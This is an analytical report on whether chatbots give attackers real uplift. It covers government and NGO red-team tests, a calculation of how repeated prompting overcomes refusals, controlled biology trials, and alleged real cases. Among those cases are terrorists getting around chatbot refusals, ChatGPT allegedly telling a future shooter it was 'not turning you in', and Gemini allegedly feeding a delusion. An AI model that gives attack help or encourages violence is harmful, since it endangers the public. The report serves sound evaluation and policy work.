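Evaluators may disagree about the same chatbot answer because they judge it by different standards. A bomb technician may dismiss a confident paragraph because the device it describes would never work. A researcher who studies extremism may count the same paragraph as a failure because the chatbot should have refused. An AI company employee who knows what the company's rules allow might call it acceptable if it was no more detailed than an encyclopedia entry. Each standard is reasonable, but readers can't tell which one was used from a headline saying that a chatbot "helped".

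The same answers can also produce different results depending on what counts as a failure. In the CCDH and CNN test, 75.8 percent of responses gave help that a user could act on. Counting every response short of a direct refusal as a failure would raise that figure to 81.1 percent, while counting only information that was hard to find elsewhere would lower it, perhaps by a lot. GAO asked whether a chatbot provided enough for an attack at any point in the test, so a chatbot that refused nine requests in ten could still fail.

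Experts' judgments may also be biased if they know that a chatbot produced an attack plan, because they may look for reasons why it would work. Researchers could guard against this by mixing the chatbot's plans with plans that people wrote using a search engine, removing the labels and asking experts to score them all. Having two experts score the same plans independently would show how much the results depend on one person's opinion.

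#### Whether testers persist

One company discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. Its representatives said the chatbot had given harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something less harmful, FedScoop reports. Walsh remarked that the company was nearly "showing off" its safeguards, but the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

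Both descriptions can be accurate. The thirds are rough, so a few harmful answers could disappear in the rounding, and a few may be all that an attacker needs. Let $p$ be the chance that a single prompt produces a seriously harmful answer, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. If the prompts were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of a harmful answer per prompt | After 1 prompt | After 10 prompts | After 300 prompts |
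|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | more than 99.9% |

A company whose chatbot gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred can truthfully report that its safeguards work 99 percent of the time, but a tester who tries 300 prompts would still nearly always get at least one harmful answer. Real prompts aren't independent, because a tester learns from each refusal. This makes success more likely than the table shows, while having an account suspended makes it less likely.

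How long a tester should persist depends on whom the test is meant to represent. A refusal may be enough to stop a teenager who asks once in a bad mood, so a test with one prompt per scenario is informative about that teenager, but it is a poor guide to someone who has already decided to attack and has all day to keep trying. A useful study would report how often the chatbot helps on the first request and how often it helps after repeated attempts, along with the number of attempts and whether the company ever suspended the account. Otherwise, a company can improve its score by making its chatbot refuse more first requests, even if the chatbot still helps persistent users just as often.

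### Information that is already public

GAO acknowledges in the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new. The main objection to all these tests is that the chatbot may have provided little uplift if a person could have found the same facts with a search engine, and a test that involves only a chatbot can't measure how much uplift it provided.

Suppose 90 percent of people who used a chatbot could produce a plan that experts considered workable. If 85 percent of similar people could do so with a search engine, the chatbot's uplift would be 5 percentage points. If only 20 percent could, the uplift would be 70 points. The chatbot's answers would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used alone to measure uplift.

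GAO replies that the chatbots combined scattered information into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". It also argues that generative AI helps less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. This is a good reply in principle, because public facts aren't much use to someone who can't tell which are correct, which are relevant or how they fit together. Experts are valuable for the same reason, even though most of what they know is in libraries.

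Speed can matter too, though how much depends on which part of an attack is slow. Suppose someone would need eight weeks to make a plan with a search engine, then six weeks to get what they need and prepare. A chatbot that cut the planning to one day would shorten the whole process from 14 weeks to a little over six, leaving relatives and police less than half as long to notice something. But if the warning signs come mainly from purchases and preparation, they would lose few chances to notice, because that part still takes six weeks. The time saved may matter most for people who would otherwise lose interest or change their minds during weeks of planning.

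The comparison in GAO's reply is weak because the agency's summary of its method describes no group that tried the same task without AI. The "weeks or months" is therefore an estimate, unlike the measured 12 hours. GAO also notes that the time can vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators knew what they were looking for and had experts to check the result. An attacker without such help would have to spend extra time checking the plan, or trust it and risk failing because of the chatbot's mistakes. At least two of the four plans had errors that the investigators discovered only by going to look.

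Without a comparison, the tests can't show whether chatbots help attackers a lot, help them a little or, for some people, hinder them. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan shootings. Some attackers evidently find chatbots worth using, but that doesn't show whether the chatbots made the attacks possible.

The objection is also much weaker against claims about safeguards. Walsh said the results were evidence that companies don't fully control their own products. That conclusion doesn't depend on what a search engine would have found, but it doesn't show that an attack has become more likely.

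A chatbot may also talk a person into an attack or out of one, which a page of search results doesn't do. CCDH and CNN found that some chatbots went along with a supposed attacker and one reliably discouraged him. For an angry 13-year-old, the tone of the reply could matter more than any fact in it. A study that compared only the quality of people's plans would miss this effect, which could raise or lower the danger.

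Researchers could measure much of the uplift without anyone building a weapon. They could randomly assign volunteers with similar training to use either a chatbot or ordinary web search, give both groups the same amount of time, and have experts score the written plans without knowing which group wrote them. Researchers would have to switch off the search engine's AI-written answers, or the study would compare one AI system with another. The scores would apply only to planning. Testing whether people can turn instructions into working results requires a practical task that is safe to attempt, and researchers have found such tasks in laboratory biology.

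## Controlled trials of AI help with laboratory biology

Laboratory biology suits trials that compare people with and without AI, because harmless materials often require the same techniques as dangerous ones. The largest trial so far in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological or chemical materials, showed no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. But in a trial of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI did several times better than novices without it.

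### Why a trial needs a comparison group

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 69 percent of novices with access to AI learned to keep laboratory cells growing, compared with 55 percent of similar novices who had only the web. Most of the AI group would therefore probably have succeeded without AI.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups. If participants had chosen their own groups, the AI group might have included more people who were good with computers or eager to finish, and nobody could have separated those advantages from the effect of AI. Random assignment can still produce unequal groups, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to cause.

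Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. If $p_{\text{AI}}$ is the share of people who succeed with AI and $p_{\text{web}}$ the share who succeed without it, then

$$RR = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{web}}}$$

Statisticians call this a risk ratio, even when the outcome measured is success. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and 2 means that it doubled the success rate. For growing cells, the ratio was 1.25. The ratio doesn't show how common success is, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 2, so the difference in percentage points is also useful.

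### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The 76 people in the web group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

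These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions. The trial therefore tested how much help the models could give, but not whether safeguards would have blocked it.

The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of genetic material. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate, so that the product of one couldn't be used in the next. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

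The main measure of success, registered before the trial began, was completing the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the web group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

#### What the interval allows

A 95 percent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the true success rate with the web alone was 6.6 percent, a ratio of 0.24 would mean a rate of 1.6 percent with AI, and a ratio of 2.62 would mean 17 percent. The result is compatible with AI that cut the success rate by three-quarters, made no difference, or more than doubled it, but it is hard to reconcile with AI that tripled it.

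The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79, and journalists might have reported that AI made novices more capable.

The difference in percentage points gives a firmer answer, with an interval from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, and the result rules out a gain that large. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to do this work within eight weeks. But a doubling from a very low rate could easily have gone unnoticed, so the trial is poor evidence that the models made no difference.

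### Single tasks and partial progress

More people completed individual tasks than completed all three central ones, so the results for each task give some further information.

| Task | Succeeded with the web only | Succeeded with AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
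| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, which the AI group also did about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. That difference deserves some caution, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and testing several tasks in more than one way makes a significant result by chance more likely.

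Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. For each of the four tasks, a statistical model gave a probability between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped people get further. It's hard to know how much this matters for safety, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 16 or might still be stuck at a difficult last step after a year.

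The researchers also combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the ratio was above 1. This analysis carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, because they added it after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. Still, it fits the results for single tasks and steps. The most likely explanation for all these results is that AI helped a little, but the trial was too small to measure the effect well.

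### Larger gains on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or worked on biology-related programming tasks, with or without AI, and did no laboratory work. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

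The paper's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, making it about 3.4 times as high (the risk ratio). Even an odds ratio of 2.63, the low end of the interval, would be a substantial improvement.

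On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the novices averaged 5 percent with the web and 28 percent with AI, while experts without AI averaged 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

Novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent on its own, while novices with AI averaged 25 percent. Some novices evidently rejected correct answers from the models or failed to ask for them. Novices were also overconfident, with or without AI. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI scored about 45 percent and those without it scored about 35 percent. In a laboratory, someone who is sure of a wrong answer could waste weeks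 on it.

Ten people without a science background did most of the written tests, so the sample was smaller than it appears from the number of answers. They switched between AI and the web from one task to the next, which controls for differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. But ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

### Written knowledge and laboratory skill

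Both results can be right, because laboratory work takes both knowledge and skill. Someone can look up the steps of a procedure, but usually needs practice to keep samples clean or recognise healthy cells under a microscope. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for people untrained in biology.

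A simple model shows how the same AI could have a large effect on a written test and a small one in a laboratory. Let $k$ be the share of people who work out the right procedure, and $s$ the share of those people who can carry it out. The share who succeed is then

$$P = k \times s$$

Suppose that after eight weeks with web access, 80 percent of people know what to do and 8 percent of those can do it, so 6.4 percent succeed. If AI raises the share who know to 95 percent and changes nothing else, 7.6 percent succeed, which is only 1.19 times as many. A written test measures only $k$, the share who know what to do. If the questions are so hard that web users get 5 percent right, AI can raise the score by a much larger ratio.

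People in a laboratory also find out when they're wrong, while people taking a test may never find out. If the cells die, people in the laboratory can look for another explanation and try again, which gives web users a chance to catch up.

The result of one task in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this explanation. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, and AI no longer seemed to help. The AI group scored 53 percent and the web group 58 percent. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

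The laboratory trial also offers some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like when done properly. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while web users became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

But lack of skill can't explain the whole gap between the two trials. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models got written knowledge wrong, often giving incorrect sequences and suggesting the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than web users did, but made correct requests at about the same rate. This part of the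 gap could shrink as models make fewer mistakes, even if they get no better at teaching manual skills.

### Smaller trials and written plans

Most other trials have asked people to write plans, because plans are much cheaper to test than laboratory work. In 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without AI. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the study found no significant difference in plan quality. The study used models from summer 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

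In 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much its models helped novices plan to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift notable and cite it as one reason the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that even the best plan in one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier trials for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

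Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial of a model that Amazon had not yet released. Of its 527 participants, about 140 worked on biology. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to improve an existing plan. The biology results didn't meet this standard, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of the AI-assisted plans. Expert-level answers therefore don't guarantee uplift, which is a good reason to be careful with chatbot tests that have no comparison group.

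The standard was strict, which makes false alarms rare but could hide a smaller real effect. Only the radiological weapons category met it. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a pilot in a real laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in one. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, at least three of the four successful people would still have been in the AI group by chance about 26 percent of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper reports that three of the five people without AI had succeeded after a second attempt, but its counts add up to two.

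The pilot is more useful for the researchers' observations. Volunteers could talk to an earlier version of ChatGPT and show it video, but it repeatedly gave them instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version in the final experiment didn't seem to do this, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

A more recent trial compared two AI models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person who used Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would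 have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI treats this as slight evidence that Beam adds no risk beyond what existing models already pose. It is reasonable for a company to check this before releasing a model, but the trial didn't measure uplift. It had no group using only the web, so it can't show whether either model helped.

| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Wrote plans with or without AI | No significant difference |
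| Anthropic, 2025 | Small (about 8–10) | Wrote plans with or without AI | Notable uplift, but serious mistakes remained |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory task with or without AI | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | About 140 in biology | Wrote plans with or without AI | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 people | Wrote plans with one of two AI models | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6, both medians zero |

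### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result of the eight-week trial. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast of people completing all three central tasks | Web only | With AI |
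|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their own work is to learn. But they expected AI to raise the success rate from 30 to 40 percent, a ratio of 1.33, which is close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates but expected AI to double the rate. The virologists' closer estimate of the ratio may be a coincidence, because there were so few of them.

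Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They gave a median of 0.7 percent when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. They evidently considered the trial relevant but thought much else would have to happen before an outbreak.

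### Objections to the laboratory trial

One objection is that the models are out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model during the trial, and many more have appeared since. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on written questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, and all scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for human experts. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models averaged 41 percent on an earlier release of that test.

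The 2025 result may no longer hold now that models score better, but the scores don't show how much more a novice could do in a laboratory. The models of 2025 already beat experts on some written tests and still made little difference there. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7 percent of people with AI to complete the central tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasters had earlier overestimated the effect of AI and may now be underestimating it.

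Critics also argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and may need help with only one difficult step. On this view, AI could make trained people dangerous well before it helps a beginner, so researchers testing novices would detect the danger too late. Defenders of these trials usually reply that novices far outnumber trained people.

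Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and that one person in a million in each group would try to make a biological weapon. On average, 100 untrained people and 0.1 trained ones would try. If the trained people succeeded one time in ten and the untrained people one time in 10,000, each group would account for the same expected number of weapons, 0.01. Nobody knows the real figures, so researchers have reason to study both groups, but they don't seem to have published a wet-lab trial of AI help for experts.

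Because the completion rate was low, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with a similar test, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. They could also raise the completion rate by choosing easier tasks or allowing more time. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should record in detail where people get stuck and how AI helps them, rather than aim for statistical significance. Those records would help explain the mechanism, but a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would still want to know the size of the effect.

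Other features of the trial could have made AI look less useful than it is. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model find the fault. However, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants also couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for advice online. A determined person would do both with or without AI, so it's unclear how the ratio would change.

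Some features of the study made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, switched off the safety classifiers, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Even the nine people who completed the central tasks hadn't shown that they could make a dangerous virus on their own.

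A new trial with current models would answer several of these objections, but such trials are slow. A co-author, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the completed trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months, independently of any company's release schedule, and using the results to check what cheaper written tests can predict.

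This would work best for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could strengthen their safeguards if a later trial had worrying results. A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When Reflection AI published its report on Beam, it described its wet-lab trials as at an early stage. Nobody seems to have published a large wet-lab trial using the models of late 2026.

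## Real plots and attacks in which chatbots were used

Researchers have to rely on arrests, court cases and people who have left armed groups to learn whether violent people turn to chatbots and what they ask. A controlled trial can't show this because its volunteers don't want to hurt anyone. These cases and accounts leave little doubt that some attackers used chatbots while planning, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the attacks would have failed, or hurt fewer people, without the chatbots.

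### Plots in Europe and North America

On 28 October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. The analysis focuses on cases in which people used a chatbot to prepare an attack and leaves out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. ICCT has counted at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in the two regions since the start of 2025.

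Its researchers believe that AI already facilitates terrorism and is quickly becoming a key feature of it. Twelve cases are enough to support the first claim, at least in the sense that plotters use chatbots. Showing that AI is becoming a key feature of terrorism would also require a count of the plots in which nobody used it.

In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning", but most details remain confidential, so the public can't tell whether the alleged use was a single question or weeks of detailed help.

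*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found a significant increase in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), the plotters used the tools to learn and plan faster, to picture how an attack might unfold, and to get step-by-step guidance. A search engine can also help with research, but it can't answer follow-up questions about a particular plan in the same way.

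Tech Against Terrorism keeps a broader list that includes mass violence as well as terrorism. *the handler was the app*, by former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram, reports that the list contains more than 30 public cases, linked to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The organisation has also linked ChatGPT to a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. It found that a group aligned with Al Qaeda had used the chatbot for research beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The figure of 70 does not estimate how many people AI killed. If a list counts everyone who died in an attack, the total is the same whether the attacker relied on a chatbot throughout or asked it something trivial.

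### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Most known plots in Europe and North America involve one person or a few people. A study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published on 10 July 2026, describes how an armed organisation, the jihadist movement Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, used chatbots. Juelich interviewed 27 former members and held 57 interviews in all. The former members came from the movement's two rival factions, one of which, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with Islamic State.

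The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described using AI before attacks to work on weapons and tactics, during attacks to adjust plans, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up special AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass questions up to a commander or a member of the unit. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

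Foreign trainers taught selected commanders to use the chatbots and provided laptops and accounts. Former members of the Islamic State faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The chatbots sometimes refused requests, but the interviewees considered this a manageable obstacle. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some interviewees had also been open to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, although Juelich wrote that the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

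#### How far to trust the accounts

Ingram points out that the study consists of testimony, with no server logs or forensic evidence. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate to seem important, play down their own part to avoid prosecution, or give an interviewer the answers she seems to want. Because the factions restricted access to the tools, some interviewees may also have been repeating what others told them.

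There are still good reasons to take the accounts seriously. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and spoke to many of the former members more than once, which gives a researcher a chance to notice inconsistencies. Members of rival factions, who had received training through different contacts, also gave similar accounts, and it would be surprising if they had all invented AI units and foreign trainers.

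The interviewees are less reliable on how much AI helped. They said it led to more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. A fighter can see that a bomb is more powerful than earlier ones, but may not know why. The foreign contacts who taught people to use chatbots belonged to networks that have long passed on weapons skills, so they could have improved the bombs without chatbots. One man said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200 and lost 60, but its commanders might have learned this from the losses.

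In another account, a commander saw a motorcycle stunt in a film and asked a chatbot how his men could copy it to get past a base's defences. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight learned the stunt. Ingram adds that they then took the base. The chatbot may have contributed something useful, but the idea came from the film. The group was also willing to lose 18 men to train eight, which few plotters in Europe or North America could do.

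Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. ICCT overstates this evidence when it cites the study as proof of how easily terrorist groups can get past "all guardrails". The interviewees described getting past the safeguards of the time, and the study did not assess whether the same approach would work on the latest ones.

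Sources disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The later dates would mean the interviewees were recalling events from further back. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024, and ASIS reports that the AI use they described was mainly from that year. The companies say their safeguards have improved since then, but the models have also become more capable, so the study is a poor guide to how much help the groups could get now.

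OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it bans terrorist activity, can disable accounts and related ones, and works with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic said that its safeguards are built to refuse such requests and that no company can counter these threats alone. In the newspaper's account, neither company confirmed or disputed that Boko Haram used its chatbot. To check, a company would need to be able to identify the group's accounts.

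*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes Boko Haram as just the start, arguing that Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other branches because it runs them as a network. This inference is reasonable, but interviews in Nigeria can't confirm it.

### Police statements and lawsuits

#### Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, a soldier in the US Army's Special Forces set off an explosion in a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the blast, which left seven people with minor injuries. Six days later, the Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

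The police released some of the soldier's questions to ChatGPT, which dealt with explosives and firearms. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The chatbot probably contributed little. As a Special Forces soldier, he had far more weapons training than most people, and if OpenAI's description is right, he could have found the answers with a search engine, though the chatbot may have saved him time.

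#### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school (Owen, *Here’s what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, 2026). Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI tried to keep the attacker's ChatGPT logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*), but a judge ordered their release in early December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

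Both sides accept that the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT and that her messages involved violence, but they disagree about how to characterize the conversations. The husband of an educational assistant who died at the school filed an amended complaint on 8 December. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote stories at the shooter's request in which she shot people. It also alleges that when she mentioned a plan to attack a shopping mall, the chatbot replied that it was "not turning you in".

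In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI says the complaints quote selectively. It says the full conversation shows that ChatGPT refused to engage with her dangerous talk and implored her to get help immediately. The company also says none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. The complaints and OpenAI could both be partly right, because a chatbot can reassure someone in one reply and urge them to get help in the next. The full logs should show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how it affected her.

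The lawsuits also concern what OpenAI knew. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a conversation from spring 2025 in which the shooter told ChatGPT about violent thoughts. Soon after the shooting, OpenAI said that it had banned her account in June 2025 for violent content and had considered contacting the Canadian police, but had decided that the messages didn't meet its threshold. It contacted the police after the attack and later disclosed that she had opened a second account. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that the new court filings allege the company failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings.

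That article's headline presents the chatbot's help as fact, but no court has ruled on it yet. Even if the judge lets the lawsuits continue, that won't prove the allegations, because a US court at this stage generally asks whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true.

Whether she would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's replies is a separate question from whether the police could have stopped her if OpenAI had told them what it knew in June 2025. The police might have been able to stop her with that information even if ChatGPT gave her no useful help. If OpenAI is right about her messages, though, the police would have learned from a warning that she might be dangerous but not where she would attack.

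#### A lawsuit against Google

In September 2025, a 36-year-old man drove, armed, to a storage facility near Miami's airport and waited for a truck. His father's lawsuit, filed in March 2026, alleges that he believed Google's chatbot, Gemini, was conscious and in love with him, and that the truck was carrying a body for the chatbot. He allegedly meant to destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later. The allegations remain unproven. Google says Gemini repeatedly told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line, Ingram reports.

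If the allegations are true, the chatbot's role was very different from the one in Las Vegas. The soldier wanted to carry out an attack and asked ChatGPT for information. The man in Florida had been using Gemini for shopping lists and travel plans two months earlier and, according to his father, had no reason to attack anyone until the chatbot gave him one. The soldier could probably have used a search engine instead, but a search engine couldn't have held the conversations alleged in the Florida case.

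### What would have happened without the chatbot

A chat log can prove that an attacker used a chatbot, and sometimes what they learned from it, but it can't show what they would have done without it. Researchers call this the counterfactual problem. A real attack happens only once, so it has no comparison group.

A summary that treats a chatbot's use as a cause of harm can make it easy to overlook whether the chatbot was needed. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitated harm. The entry names no attack or date, so readers can't check whether anyone needed that information.

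Suppose plots succeed $RR$ times as often with a chatbot as without one, and a chatbot never causes a plot to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The share of successful chatbot-assisted attacks that would have failed without the chatbot is then

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

| Success with a chatbot, compared with success without one | Share of successful attacks that needed the chatbot | Out of 10 such attacks |
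|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 0 |
| 1.25 times as high | 20% | 2 |
| 2 times as high | 50% | 5 |
| 5 times as high | 80% | 8 |

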